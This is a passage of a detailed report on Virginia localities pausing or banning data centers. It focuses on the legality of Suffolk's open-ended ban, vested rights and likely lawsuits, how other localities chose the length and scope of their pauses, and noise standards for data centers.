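The hearings Fairfax held in March 1974 did not make its second ordinance valid, because Fairfax lacked the legal authority to pass it. If a court decided that Suffolk's ban was the same kind of measure, the city's notices and hearings would not make the ban valid either.

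The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests, though, because it covered only site plans and preliminary plats. Approving those is a ministerial act, meaning that officials must approve a plan that meets the rules and a court can order them to do so. On appeal, the landowners did not contest the freeze on rezonings and special permits, and the court assumed without deciding that it was valid.

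### How lawyers read the law now

Many lawyers state the rule more broadly than the court did. *The Recurring Quixotic Quest for Zoning Moratoria in Northern Virginia* (2013), by the law firm Bean, Kinney & Korman, cites *Horne* for the proposition that zoning moratoria are illegal in Virginia. Bobby Jones, the county attorney of Isle of Wight, which borders Suffolk, took the same position in 2024, after Supervisor Renee Rountree proposed pausing approvals of housing rezonings for seven months while a task force studied the county's growth. Jones said that Virginia "does not allow moratoriums, even temporarily, on land use applications".

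Leo Rogers, Loudoun County's attorney, took a slightly less strict view. On 22 July 2026 Loudoun's supervisors voted 6-1 to have staff study a pause on all data center applications. Rogers told them that moratoria are illegal except in narrow circumstances, such as when Virginia Beach delayed building permits during a water crisis. He also warned that a pause probably could not cover projects that staff approve without a board vote. That warning follows closely from *Horne*, which was about these ministerial approvals.

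Chesapeake's city attorney, Catherine Lindley, was more encouraging. She relied on state law, which gives a locality 12 months to act on an application. Her council put off data center decisions for eight months, so an applicant who filed on the first day of the delay could still get a vote before the deadline.

Lindley and Jones seem to disagree, because Isle of Wight's pause would have been a month shorter than Chesapeake's, so it would also have fit within the 12 months. They may differ partly because the two localities wanted to stop different things. Jones said staff have to review a rezoning application once a developer files it, and that supervisors can choose only when to hold their hearing within the year. On that view, a council may schedule its vote late but may not announce that it will approve nothing for a while. *Horne* does not settle which of them is right.

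Chesapeake combined delay with a text amendment. The August amendment sent by-right projects to the council as well, and the council could then take its 12 months to act on them. This combination is probably the safest way for a Virginia locality to get a short pause, because the state code authorizes each part.

Lindley's argument would not support Suffolk's ban, which has no end date, because a council can take its full 12 months but can't extend them indefinitely. It is unclear what Suffolk's city attorney told the council, or whether the council discussed *Horne* in public.

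### Is the Suffolk ban zoning or a moratorium?

The case for the ban starts with the city's power to amend its zoning code, which state law expressly grants. Prince William County (2026) cites the same power for its own data center amendment. The ban therefore satisfies the Dillon Rule as long as it counts as a zoning amendment.

Suffolk's ban looks like a zoning change. In *Horne*, the court noted that Fairfax's ordinance did not purport to change zoning classifications. Land stayed zoned for uses such as houses or offices, but the county refused to look at plans for them. Suffolk's council asked for a change in what the city's Unified Development Ordinance allows. Owners of industrial land can still file plans for a warehouse or factory, and staff still have to process them. Staff can also process plans for a data center and then reject them, which is how zoning normally works.

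Courts also give zoning decisions more leeway. A Virginia court upholds one if its reasonableness is "fairly debatable", a standard that the worries about noise, water and electricity would easily meet. When the *Horne* court considered rulings from other states, it declined to rely on four that had upheld temporary rezonings, because those rezonings had not frozen development. This suggests that the court saw a difference between temporary rezoning and a development freeze, though it did not find that Virginia allows temporary rezoning.

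The case against the ban is that the council has hardly tried to present it as anything but a pause. Duman said in June that the city would not consider data centers "until we're in a better position to do that", and McNamara called the adopted measure a moratorium meant to create time. Fairfax's supervisors had the same purpose in 1974, when they wanted to hold off development while planners wrote new rules.

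Suffolk couldn't rely on calling its ban a zoning measure. Fairfax had also put its pause into its zoning code, but the court in *Horne* held that the disputed parts, "though designated and adopted as a zoning ordinance", were really a subdivision ordinance. A court could likewise look at what Suffolk's ban does. An opponent could also argue that because the zoning law examined in *Horne* allowed temporary zoning in one situation, annexation, the legislature did not intend to allow it in others.

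The case for the ban is stronger. The court in *Horne* found no power to suspend the filing of plans, but a city doesn't need that power to change its list of permitted uses. Suffolk's position is even stronger if the UDO already prohibited data centers as an unlisted use, because then the amendment didn't take away any use that owners had.

All of this depends on the adopted wording, which the press coverage does not include. Davis reported that the measure halts applications. If that is shorthand for a prohibition, the argument above holds. If the ordinance requires staff to refuse applications, that part resembles the one Fairfax lost on, and a court could strike it down while leaving a prohibition in place. Virginia Beach's pause has the same weakness if it covers by-right projects, since its city council approved a halt on new applications, according to WTKR's *Virginia Beach city council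 approves 12-month moratorium on new data center applications*.

The ban's lack of an end date may help Suffolk on this question. Zoning rules last until the council changes them, so an open-ended ban looks more like ordinary zoning than one with a fixed end date. Fairfax's ordinance had an expiry date and was still invalidated.

### Warrenton's permanent ban

Warrenton, a northern Virginia town with about 290 acres of industrial land, removed data centers from its zoning code with no plan to bring them back. The council had added them in August 2021 as a use that needed a special use permit. It approved one permit, for an Amazon data center, by a 4-3 vote in February 2023, and the town approved the project's site plan in April 2024. In March 2025 the council, by then hostile to data centers, began amending the code to remove them.

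The planning commission had doubts. At an April work session, its secretary, Darine Barbour, pointed out that the council could already refuse any data center it disliked and asked for data to justify the change. Another commissioner wrote that the amendment felt arbitrary. The chair, Ryan Stewart, said he knew of no other place in Virginia that had made data centers a prohibited use, according to Warrenton Planning Commission's *Planning Commission Regular Meeting* (2025).

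Patrick Corish, the associate town attorney, saw no legal obstacle. He said a council can add uses to its code and remove them, and may pass ordinances "as the political winds go". Stewart asked whether removing the use would be a taking. Corish thought it would not be, unless an owner already had a vested right.

The commission recommended the amendment 4-1 in May. Warrenton Town Council's *An Ordinance to Approve ZOTA-25-1* (2025) includes a finding that a data center "does not further the health, safety and welfare of the public" and cites the general power to amend zoning. The council appears to have adopted the ordinance on 8 July 2025, the date it bears and the day of the public hearing, but the vote count is unclear.

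Warrenton's ban gives Suffolk an example of another locality using the ordinary amendment power to prohibit data centers everywhere. But a Virginia court might not accept that the power to ban a use permanently includes the power to ban it temporarily, because under the Dillon Rule each power needs its own source. Warrenton's council also decided that data centers were bad for the town, which is a judgment about land use, while Suffolk's decided that the city was not ready for them. A court could regard Suffolk's reason as a reason for a delay rather than for a zoning rule, although a lack of standards for noise and water is arguably a land use reason too.

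Legal disputes have continued since Warrenton's ban, but the ones on record are about the Amazon project. Residents sued in March 2023 to invalidate the 2021 amendment and Amazon's permit. The Town of Warrenton's *Staff Report* (2025) warned that several cases were pending and that removing data centers from the zoning ordinance might make the approved data center a nonconforming use, one that predates the rule against it. Amazon later appealed a zoning determination dated 24 October 2025 to the town's board of zoning appeals, arguing that Warrenton had given it "unequivocal permission and assurances". It is unclear how the appeal ended, or whether anyone has challenged the 2025 amendment itself.

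### Vested rights

Owners generally have no right to keep the zoning they have. The exception is a vested right, and the test for one is in the Code of Virginia's *§ 15.2-2307. Vested rights not impaired; nonconforming uses*. A later zoning change does not affect a landowner who has done three things:

1. obtained a "significant affirmative governmental act" that allows a specific project and remains in effect
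2. relied on that act in good faith
3. taken on extensive obligations, or spent substantial sums, in diligent pursuit of the project and in reliance on the act

The section lists seven qualifying acts, including a rezoning for a specific use, a special use permit with conditions, a variance, and approval of a site plan. Filing a plan is not among them. The list is not exhaustive, but courts have been strict about adding to it.

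*Board of Supervisors of Stafford County v. Crucible, Inc.* (Goodwyn, 2009), a Supreme Court of Virginia case, closely resembles the problem in Suffolk's code. A company wanted to build a security training facility on land where schools were a by-right use. The zoning administrator confirmed in a letter that the facility would count as a school, but added that this was subject to change. Before the company got a site plan approved, the county began requiring a conditional use permit for schools in that district. The company lost because the administrator had only classified the facility and had not approved the project.

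The court took the same view of a housing project in 2014. A landowner in Prince George County, south of Richmond, planned about 250 clustered homes, and the interim planning director wrote that his land qualified for by-right development. A few months later, the county repealed the rules that allowed it. McClanahan (2014) explained in *Board of Supervisors of Prince George County v. McQueen* that an owner needs a "clear, express, and unambiguous" approval of a specific plan. The landowner's by-right status came from the county's ordinance, so the county could end that status by repealing it.

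The legislature softened this in 2010, too late for either project. A zoning administrator's written decision that a specific use is allowed on an owner's land now qualifies once nobody can appeal it and staff can no longer change it. Under state law, staff generally cannot change such a decision after 60 days.

### A developer in Suffolk

Suppose a developer owned land in one of Suffolk's industrial districts in summer 2026 and wanted to build a data center by right, arguing that it was a kind of warehouse. If the ban is a valid prohibition, whether the developer could build depends on what they already had when the vote took place.

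| Position on 21 October 2026 | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Filed a site plan in August, not yet approved | The ban applies |
| Held a letter from early October classing the project as a warehouse | The ban applies, because the decision was not yet final |
| Held an approved site plan but had spent little since the approval | The ban probably applies |
| Held an approved site plan and had spent heavily in reliance on it | The project can go ahead |
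| Had filed nothing, and files a site plan in November | The ban applies |

The August developer has the most arguable case. The old code was in force until 21 October, and staff had to review the plan under it. If they had missed the legal deadline for a decision, the developer could have asked a court to order one. This would have helped only before the council voted, because a missed deadline doesn't count as approval. The developer would also have had to win the argument over whether a data center is a warehouse, and the UDO's industry classification test favored the other side.

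A council can be more generous to projects already under review. According to McGuireWoods, a law firm, Loudoun exempted some pending applications when it ended by-right approval in 2025. The site had to be more than 500 feet from homes, and the developer had to keep pursuing the project without enlarging it by more than 5%. It is unclear whether Suffolk's ban has a similar exemption, but the council had little reason to write one, since no applications seem to have been pending.

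A developer with an approved plan would usually have paid for the land and engineering drawings before the approval, and so could not have spent that money in reliance on it. A binding construction contract signed after the approval would be better evidence of reliance. The city might also question the good faith of a developer who hurried to get an approval after the council announced its plans in June, though the law has no rule that knowing about a possible change rules out good faith.

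A data center with vested rights would become a nonconforming use once it was running. The city could forbid it to expand, and the owner could lose the right to operate it by stopping for more than two years, but the city could not use zoning to shut it down. Alexandria tried to do so with a power plant that had operated for decades, and the Supreme Court of Virginia ruled that the city's zoning amendment had impaired the operator's vested right (Apgar, 2019).

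In November a developer has no vested right and would have to challenge the ban itself. If staff rejected the developer's plan after 20 November, the deadline for suing over the council's vote, the developer would probably need to argue that the ban was void from the start. *Horne* would be most useful if staff had refused even to accept the plan.

### Lawsuits and what a court could order

The most likely challenger is an owner of industrial land with a buyer or a rejected plan, like the landowners in *Horne*. An owner with neither could still argue that the ban lowered the land's value, but would have trouble showing a loss while no data center company was interested in Suffolk.

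A developer who won in court might still not get to build a data center. In *Horne*, the trial judge declared the pause void as far as it blocked plats and site plans. He ordered the county to accept the plans and process them promptly, but not to approve them. Under a similar order in Suffolk, staff would review the developer's plans under the old UDO, whose treatment of data centers is uncertain. The council could meanwhile pass a better-drafted prohibition, which would stop the project unless the developer's rights had vested first. A court could go further if the council itself had turned down a rezoning without good reason. Jones said a judge would order the approval in such a case.

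An owner could also claim compensation for a taking. That claim would be hard to win under Corish's view that nothing is taken before a right vests, and owners in Suffolk's industrial districts can still use their land for everything else the UDO allows.

It is unclear whether anyone has sued over a data center pause in Virginia. Venable's July survey of the new pauses does not mention a lawsuit, but some were only weeks old at the time. Earlier pauses offer little guidance. Prince William County froze housing rezonings for a year from late 2006, and The Smithfield Times could not establish whether anyone had challenged the freeze.

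Developers have little reason to sue over a short pause. The Supreme Court decided *Horne* in 1975, the year Fairfax's pause was due to end anyway. Many developers would also rather wait a year than fight a council whose votes they will need later. Waiting is less attractive in Suffolk because nobody knows when the ban will end.

Residents, by contrast, have already won a major case against a locality for allowing data centers. On 31 March 2026, the Court of Appeals of Virginia held that Prince William County's rezonings of three rural tracts for data centers were void from the start because the county had not properly advertised its 2023 meeting (Boleman, 2026, *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio*). Suffolk may therefore be more likely to be sued when it lifts the ban and approves its first project than it is now.

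## Choosing how long a pause lasts and what it covers

Suffolk's ban has no reported end date, and Mayor Duman wanted it to cover data centers of every size. Chesapeake, Virginia Beach, Prince William County and Loudoun County also acted in the second half of 2026, but each chose a time limit or a narrower scope.

| Locality | Vote in 2026 | Length | What it covers | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
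| Chesapeake | 21 July, 9-0 | Up to eight months | Rezonings and conditional use permits for data centers | A data center policy or the time limit, whichever comes first |
| Virginia Beach | 18 August, unanimous | 12 months | New data center applications | Zoning rules for data centers or the time limit |
| Prince William County | 22 September, unanimous | No pause | New data centers outside a special zone, which now generally need a special use permit | Nothing, unless the supervisors amend the code again |
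| Suffolk | 21 October, 8-0 | No reported end date | Data centers in all districts, probably of all sizes | Permanent rules |
| Loudoun County | Mid-November, 7-1 with one abstention | 12 months | Data center and substation applications that need a board vote | The time limit |

### Which applications a pause stops

Chesapeake's work on data centers began with the project it rejected in June 2025, near the Etheridge neighborhood. City staff and the planning commission then spent months drafting standards. The commission recommended a policy and a zoning amendment on 8 July 2026, according to WMRA's *Chesapeake City Council approves 8-month hold on data center applications* (2026). Many residents thought the draft was too weak, and two weeks later the council put applications on hold for up to eight months to allow more time for the standards.

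The July resolution did not cover by-right projects, so for the next four weeks a developer with suitably zoned land could still have built a data center. Councilmember Amanda Newins proposed the amendment that closed this gap on 18 August. It left most of the detailed standards for later, so the city could close the gap quickly.

Praetorian Fund, an investor and developer, announced that month that it had bought a 4,000-acre property in southeastern Chesapeake, WVTF reported. Its portfolio includes a data center company, but the fund had not disclosed its plans for the land. City officials said the July pause already applied there because the site has no connection to public utilities. Because of the gap, the pause might not have applied to a buyer with an industrial site that already had utility connections.

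Loudoun took the two steps in the opposite order. Its supervisors ended by-right approval on 18 March 2025 by a 7-2 vote, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*. When they adopted a pause in 2026, most new data centers already needed the board's approval, so pausing its votes was enough to stop them.

Loudoun County's supervisors originally considered a broader pause. Their July proposal also covered site plans, which staff approve, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026). Staff were to bring it back on 15 September with a legal analysis. It is unclear what the board did that day, but it adopted a pause two months later, which Cornfield (2026) reported on 18 November in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*. The adopted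 pause covers only applications that need a board vote, according to EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación de nuevos* (2026). The county attorney had warned in July that a pause probably could not cover more than that.

Loudoun's pause also covers electrical substations, but the board can make exceptions for applications that concern grid reliability. Including substations makes sense because a county that paused only the buildings could end up approving the equipment to power them. The exception matters because a substation can serve homes as well as data centers.

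The pause does little about projects that Loudoun had already exempted from its 2025 change. FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects* reports 23 such projects in development but not yet built. Two supervisors, Juli Briskman and Laura Tekrony, wanted to require hearings and a board vote for these as well. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* describes a resolution that would have put an expiration date on the exempt plans. The board delayed its vote and asked the county attorney for advice because it wanted to avoid lawsuits. Revoking such exemptions is harder than granting them, and Suffolk was lucky to have no known applicants who needed one.

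### Ending by-right approval without a pause

Prince William's supervisors chose to keep taking applications. In 2016 the county had created a Data Center Opportunity Zone, where developers could build without special permission. Lewis reported in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals* that on 22 September 2026 the supervisors shrank the zone and required a special use permit for most new data centers outside it. The change does not affect data centers that already exist, are under construction or have a site plan.

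Lewis also wrote that the vote ended by-right approval across the county, but that does not quite fit with a permit requirement that applies only outside the zone. By-right approval may still be available inside the smaller zone, where companies are already building.

The supervisors voted earlier than they had planned. If they adopted the amendment they had started on 9 June, it took them 105 days, three weeks less than Suffolk took to pass its temporary ban. A locality that only wants to stop by-right projects therefore may not save time by passing a pause first.

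This approach also has no deadline for the county to miss, and it lets the supervisors approve a project they like. But they must judge each application under whatever standards they have. Prince William can probably manage that because it has dealt with data centers for years. Suffolk lacks that experience, and the Stratford solar farm showed that a council can vote on a project without asking for the right conditions. If Suffolk had only required a permit, its first applicant could have arrived before the city knew what conditions to set.

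Requiring a permit can be a major barrier in practice. Industry supporters have argued that it delays new development, though none of them spoke during public comment before the September vote. That night the supervisors also unanimously rejected a Dominion substation on Vint Hill Road. Dominion said such projects keep the grid reliable for homes, schools and hospitals as well as data centers. Loudoun presumably had this sort of case in mind when it allowed exceptions.

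### A fixed end date or an open one

On 8 June 2026, the city council of Charlotte, North Carolina, stopped new data center applications for 150 days, until 5 November. Staff would spend the first 75 days studying data centers and the other 75 proposing any changes to the city code and taking them to a hearing and a vote.

During the initial pause, the city convened a task force, held six public sessions and worked with the World Resources Institute, a research organization, on a report about the effects of data centers, but it did not finish new rules. On 26 October, ten days before the pause was due to end, the council extended it to no later than 18 October 2027, according to the City of Charlotte. The pause could now last just over 16 months, more than three times as long as the council first planned. The city still intends to hire a consultant to help with the policy language.

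Montgomery County, Maryland, also started with a short pause, imposed for six months by executive order in June. By early August, the county had approved an 18-month moratorium. Neighboring Prince George's County started with a two-year pause, after a task force had reviewed the subject, as Venable noted.

*Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a guide from the research group AI Now Institute, recommends a pause of at least 180 days so that residents have time to hear about the issue and take part. Suffolk would need longer, because it took 126 days to pass a simple prohibition. If permanent rules took as long to adopt, a 180-day pause would leave 54 days to write them, and an eight-month pause like Chesapeake's would leave about 117.

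Chesapeake's progress suggests that even this is optimistic. If it uses its full eight months, it will finish in March 2027, about 21 months after it rejected the project that prompted the work. At that pace Suffolk, whose staff began in May 2026, would finish around February 2028, though it could go faster by borrowing from Chesapeake's drafts.

The best argument for a fixed end date is that the council has to vote in public to extend the pause. Charlotte's council held a hearing on its extension, so residents and developers could ask what the city had done since June. An end date also helps landowners decide whether to wait, although Charlotte's extension shows that they can't rely on it much. Suffolk's council can leave its ban in place without ever voting on it again, a risk Commissioner Edwards raised in September.

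The argument for an open-ended pause is that a fixed one can expire before the new rules are ready. How much this matters depends on what the zoning code allows when the pause ends. If Chesapeake's pause expires with no policy in place, developers will still need a conditional use permit because of the August amendment. The risk is greater in Virginia Beach, where planning commission chair John Coston warned the council in May that developers could build data centers by right in industrial districts. They will be able to do so again unless the city changes its code during the 12-month pause.

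Suffolk's situation is closer to Virginia Beach's. If the ban expired, the old UDO would apply again, with its uncertain treatment of data centers, so an open-ended ban is safer. The council could still set a deadline for staff to deliver draft rules, and leave the ban in force if they were late. There is no report that it has done this.

Loudoun's pause runs until about November 2027, which leaves time for delays in the new standards it expected to finish that spring.

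A pause could also depend on a condition instead of a date. A state bill from Delegate Irene Shin, HB 1515, would temporarily stop approvals of data centers if requests to connect to energy infrastructure remained unfulfilled, according to Cardinal News' *new governor could see new versions of old bills* (2026). This ties the pause to one of the problems data centers cause, but it would be a poor fit for Suffolk. The city is waiting mainly because it has no rules for data centers, and more power lines would not change that.

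### All sizes or only large ones

A ban on data centers of all sizes is easier to write, because the city doesn't have to decide what counts as large. Virginia Beach found that hard. Its staff told the planning commission on 12 August that there were no established best practices for defining data centers, as WTKR reported. Places that have picked a threshold have picked very different ones:

- Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers over 5,000 square feet, about the size of a basketball court, for a year. It later banned those over 12,500 square feet.
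- Durham County, North Carolina, set its limit at 100,000 square feet in a nine-month pause, which Jones (2026), in *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*, describes. The limit also applies to expansions of existing data centers.
- Savannah's proposed pause, in the agenda item from the City of Savannah, would start at an electrical capacity of 10 megawatts.
- Montgomery County's starts at 25 megawatts, according to S&P Global (2026). That is roughly the average use of 20,000 American homes.

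A floor-area limit is easy to check on a building plan, but a building full of AI chips could be under the limit and still strain the grid. Electricity demand measures that strain better, though the city has to rely more on the developer's figures. Either kind of limit gives developers a reason to split one project into several smaller ones. Montgomery County dealt with this by adding up the demand of a group of facilities.

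The argument for covering only large data centers is that they cause most of the trouble. A small one may be important to a local business and barely noticeable to the neighbors. This matters particularly to Virginia Beach, which wants to protect the businesses that depend on its undersea cables.

Peter Wallace, the city's director of information technology, divided data centers into cable landing sites, colocation facilities, traditional data centers and hyperscale data centers, according to Janney. Traditional and hyperscale data centers typically use much more land, electricity and water than the other two types. The ban the council requested in June used these categories instead of a size limit, and it still let cable and colocation companies apply for permits.

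A weakness of exempting all colocation facilities is that "colocation" describes who uses a building, regardless of its size. A company could build a very large one and rent it to AI firms. The council could refuse such a project under the permit requirement, but not under the exemption.

Virginia Beach adopted a pause with a different scope in August. WTKR reported that it does not affect existing facilities such as Globalinx, which handles undersea cables. A new cable company may have to wait, since the pause covers new applications. Mayor Dyer described its target as "the large scale and hyper", so the city may intend to exempt smaller facilities, but the press accounts do not make this clear.

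Globalinx could be the first company to make the city decide whether an existing business's new building counts as a new data center. A week before the vote, the city's development authority agreed to sell the company nine acres at Corporate Landing Business Park for a future phase of its expansion. The question will arise if Globalinx needs a permit for that phase before the pause ends.

A city can also make a pause too broad by borrowing an old definition. Charlotte's code treats data centers as "telecommunications and data storage facilities", a category that includes telephone switching systems. A pause based on that definition could stop a phone company from putting up a small equipment building, even if nobody objected to it.

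Suffolk has less reason than Virginia Beach to make exceptions. It has no cable landing business to protect, and covering data centers of every size avoids choosing a threshold before its planners have studied the question. The ban would burden ordinary organizations, such as a hospital that wanted a separate building for its servers. That burden is small if the ban lasts a few months, but it would be harder to justify after two years. The council could avoid most of it without setting a size threshold by limiting the ban to sites where a data center is the main use, as Cleveland did.

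### The politics after Suffolk's vote

On 3 November, less than two weeks after Suffolk's vote, Chesapeake's voters filled five of the nine seats on their city council. All five winners had signed a petition opposing data centers, according to Holly (2026), in *All 5 Chesapeake council winners say they oppose data centers*. In July, some residents had accused the council of using its pause to push the issue past the election. "You've had four years," one resident, Ozan Duran, told the members. If delay was the aim, it seems to have left the decision to a council less friendly to the industry, since petition signers will hold at least five of the nine votes once the winners take office.

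Chesapeake may not be able to ban data centers permanently. City Attorney Catherine Lindley told residents in July that state law does not allow an outright ban, although Warrenton's lawyer had seen no obstacle to one. But since August every new data center in Chesapeake has needed the council's approval, so a majority opposed to data centers could reject each one. Developers who give up on Chesapeake might look at Suffolk next, which would make Suffolk's ban more useful than it was when nobody had applied to build there.

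The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, objects to pauses in general. It said Loudoun's could hurt jobs and investment and lead to legal disputes, according to EcoPortal. FOX 5 DC's *More pushback against new data centers across DMV* reported the group's claim that Montgomery County's pause hangs a "closed for business" sign on the county and cuts off valuable revenue. Its representatives put the industry's state and local taxes in Virginia at $2.7 billion for 2024.

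Data centers bring in substantial revenue, especially in Loudoun, which has about 245 built or under construction and collects roughly $1 billion in taxes from the industry. Briskman, who proposed the county's pause, acknowledged in News From The States' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026) that the money had fully funded schools and put millions into housing, but she also said the county had become "fiscally over reliant" on data centers. A 12-month pause puts some of Loudoun's future growth at risk, but not the taxes from existing buildings.

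Suffolk has no comparable income to lose, but the coalition's point about signals applies more strongly there. A company can plan around a 12-month pause but not one with no end date. A developer choosing between sites might rule out Suffolk and not come back when the rules are ready. That would be a loss only if the city wants data centers, and its council has not said that it does.

Some opponents want the state to act. The Chesapeake Climate Action Network Action Fund, an environmental group, is campaigning with partner organizations for a temporary halt to new approvals across Virginia while the state sets enforceable standards for where data centers can go, how they protect the environment and how they involve residents. The group's *Chesapeake Pauses Data Center Approvals Amid Growing Calls for Virginia Statewide Moratorium* quotes its regional organizer, Michelle Ueltschi, calling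 Chesapeake's decision a possible model for state lawmakers. Chesapeake's July resolution is narrower than the general halt the campaign wants, because it did not cover by-right projects.

Roanoke, a city in western Virginia, joined the push in November, when its council added a two-year moratorium to its list of requests to the General Assembly, according to *Two-year data center moratorium is needed* (Verrelli, 2026). Vice Mayor Terry McGuire said a pause would be prudent because the industry had expanded so rapidly. Two years is much longer than any time limit Virginia localities have set for themselves.

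Lawmakers had filed several bills by mid-October to temporarily pause all data center development in the state, according to The Alexandria Brief's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026). Virginia has over 680 data centers in operation or planned, and some legislators think the governor's plan does not go far enough. Shin's bill, HB 1515, will also be before the session that starts in January 2027, because a House subcommittee carried it over from 2026 instead of voting it through. That delay suggests that a statewide pause will not pass easily, although results like Chesapeake's may have changed some minds.

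A state law could settle whether Virginia allows such pauses, but it would not necessarily replace Suffolk's ban. If a statewide pause ended before the city finished its rules, Suffolk would still need its own measure to keep the first developer waiting.

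## Writing the permanent rules

When Wyne briefed the council in May, he also outlined Suffolk's permanent rules. They will probably set standards for noise, setbacks and buffers (planted strips along the edge of a site). Developers might also have to submit an analysis of their power and water needs. According to WHRO, staff were looking for parts of zoning districts that would keep data centers away from homes, schools and parks, and the rules could treat data centers differently depending on the resources they use.

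The city does not seem to have published a draft or a schedule since then. Wyne said his staff were studying places with more data centers. Virginia has no statewide rules on where data centers can go, so other localities' codes are the best guide to what Suffolk might adopt.

### Noise

Most of the noise from a data center comes from cooling fans, which run day and night. Backup generators are louder, but they run mainly during tests and power cuts.

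The decibel scale is logarithmic, so ten more decibels means ten times the sound energy, which most people hear as about twice as loud. Two identical fans side by side are only 3 decibels louder than one.

Noise rules usually use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which adjust a reading for the ear's weak response to low-pitched sound. This works badly for data centers. In *The thousand-dollar line*, a commentary on Virginia's noise rules, Turner (2026) pointed out that the adjustment subtracts about 39 decibels at 31.5 hertz, a very deep hum. A 60-decibel hum at that pitch would therefore read as about 21 dBA, quieter than a whisper.

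Houses make the problem worse because walls block high-pitched sound better than low, so people indoors hear mostly rumble. Nelson Acoustics' *Prince William County Noise Ordinance Update* (2025), a memo from the county's noise consultant, estimates that a wood-frame house with its windows slightly open cuts sound by 25 decibels at 1,000 hertz but only 11 decibels at 31.5 hertz.

Prince William's limits at the time were 60 dBA by day and 55 at night. The consultant judged them using a day-night average, which adds 10 decibels to night-time noise because people are trying to sleep. A steady sound at 55 dBA has a day-night average of 62, and a moderate amount of low-frequency noise raises the effective figure to 65. The consultant considered day-night averages above 55 incompatible with suburban homes and those above 50 incompatible with rural ones.

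It recommended separate limits for nine bands of pitch, which together allow about 48 dBA by day and 43 at night. It also forecast what share of residents would be "highly annoyed", meaning ready to go beyond occasional complaints to organized opposition or a lawsuit:

| Neighborhood | Old night limit, when the noise is new | Old night limit, long term | Recommended limits, when the noise is new | Recommended limits, long term |
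|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 25% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Suburban | 40% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Rural | 55% | 40% | 25% | 15% |

These are medians from general research on community noise, so a particular neighborhood could react more strongly. Even under the recommended limits, a quarter of rural residents would be highly annoyed at first.

### What Prince William did with the advice

A draft from Prince William County (2025) would have limited noise on residential land to 52 dBA by day and 47 dBA at night. It also had limits of 65 dBC by day and 60 dBC at night, using C-weighted decibels, which count low-pitched sound almost in full. The consultant's recommended night limits for individual frequency bands add up to about 60 dBC, so the draft was roughly as strict on low frequencies as the consultant's advice.

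According to Turner, the county then raised all 18 recommended values (nine bands, day and night) by 6 decibels, which allows about four times the sound energy. On 28 October 2025 the supervisors adopted a C-weighted limit instead and kept the bands only as an advisory tool. The vote was 5-2, according to Citizen Portal's *Prince William adopts new noise rules for data centers* (2025), an AI-written meeting summary. The value of the C-weighted limit is unclear.

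A single C-weighted limit is easier to enforce than separate limits for nine frequency bands. Occoquan District's *Boddye's Noise Ordinance Revisions Offer Balance and Accountability*, from the office of the supervisor who sponsored the change, argued that the change would protect residents and give businesses clear direction. But a single total can hide a strong tone in one band, and that tone may be what keeps someone awake.

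The two accounts also differ on what the industry objected to. Citizen Portal reported that companies cited the cost and difficulty of retrofits. Turner quotes a county official who wrote that data center representatives understood the ordinance "won't impact their business" but worried about the message it sent. Both could be true. The official wrote in September, more than a month before the vote, and companies with older buildings may have had different concerns from those planning new ones.

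Prince William County began enforcing its noise rules on 1 May 2026. Violators face rising civil fines, then misdemeanor charges if they do not fix the problem, according to the county's *Steady Tonal Noise*. The supervisors asked for a report on enforcement six to 12 months after that date, so it should arrive by May 2027. Suffolk's planners would do well to wait for it before choosing a noise standard, or at least to call the county staff who take the readings.

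Chesapeake has not yet set its noise limits. Turner reported that the city's planners rejected residents' requests for stricter limits this summer, saying their draft already matched Prince William County's, which they called the strictest in Virginia. In August, the council removed the noise limits from the draft and put off deciding on them.

### How a property-line limit works

Many noise rules apply at the data center's property line. York County (2025), across the James River from Suffolk, drafted a limit there of 55 dBA or the existing background noise, whichever is greater. James City County's *Adoption of Board Policy to Address Data Center Facilities* (2025) contains the same 55-decibel standard.

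York's limit is generous for a quiet area. The consultant's median night-time readings from eight places in Prince William County were roughly 38 dBA overall. Notes from Prince William County (2025) include one resident's night-time readings of 32 to 35 decibels. A data center that just met York's limit could be about 20 decibels above those levels at the boundary, which most listeners would hear as four times as loud. The consultant associated an increase of only 5 decibels with widespread complaints.

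To enforce a limit, an inspector has to separate the data center's noise from everything else. Suppose a meter reads 50 decibels with the data center running, and the background alone is 45. The data center contributes

10 × log₁₀(10^5.0 − 10^4.5) ≈ 48 decibels.

If the background were 48 decibels, the two readings would be less than 3 decibels apart, and the inspector could not reliably work out the data center's share of the noise. Prince William's consultant treats such cases as unenforceable, even though neighbors might hear the hum.

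Nobody is likely to switch off a data center for a noise test, so a background reading from before construction is valuable. York's draft requires nighttime readings from at least four corners of the site, and Fairfax County has required noise studies before and after construction since 2024, so Turner's statement that no Virginia locality requires a background reading is too broad. In York and James City, the reading can only raise the limit, because a data center is allowed 55 decibels even where the background is 35.

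Both counties also provide for checks after a data center opens. York's zoning administrator could order more studies at the owner's expense. James City asks for one within a year of opening, with all equipment, including the generators, running at maximum capacity. According to WMRA (2026), some Chesapeake residents have asked their council to make data centers report noise monitoring results, so noise would be measured even if no neighbor had complained.

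The two counties disagree about when to test generators. York's draft allows it between 5 and 8 p.m. on weekdays, for no more than an hour a week. James City prefers 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., when more neighbors are likely to be out.

Suffolk already limits solar farms to 45 dBA at nearby homes, but the same limit would allow more noise overall from a data center because solar inverters stop at night. A data center running at 45 dBA around the clock would have a day-night average of about 52, which the consultant's scale rates as marginal for suburbs and above the limit for rural areas. Data centers would also need a separate limit on low frequencies.

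Prince William's consultant advised against lowering the noise limit by another 5 decibels, because it would then be about the same as the background noise in much of the county and hard to enforce. The consultant noted that rural residents would benefit most from the lower limit. Suffolk has a lot of rural land, so it could reasonably set a lower limit there than near its highways and warehouses.

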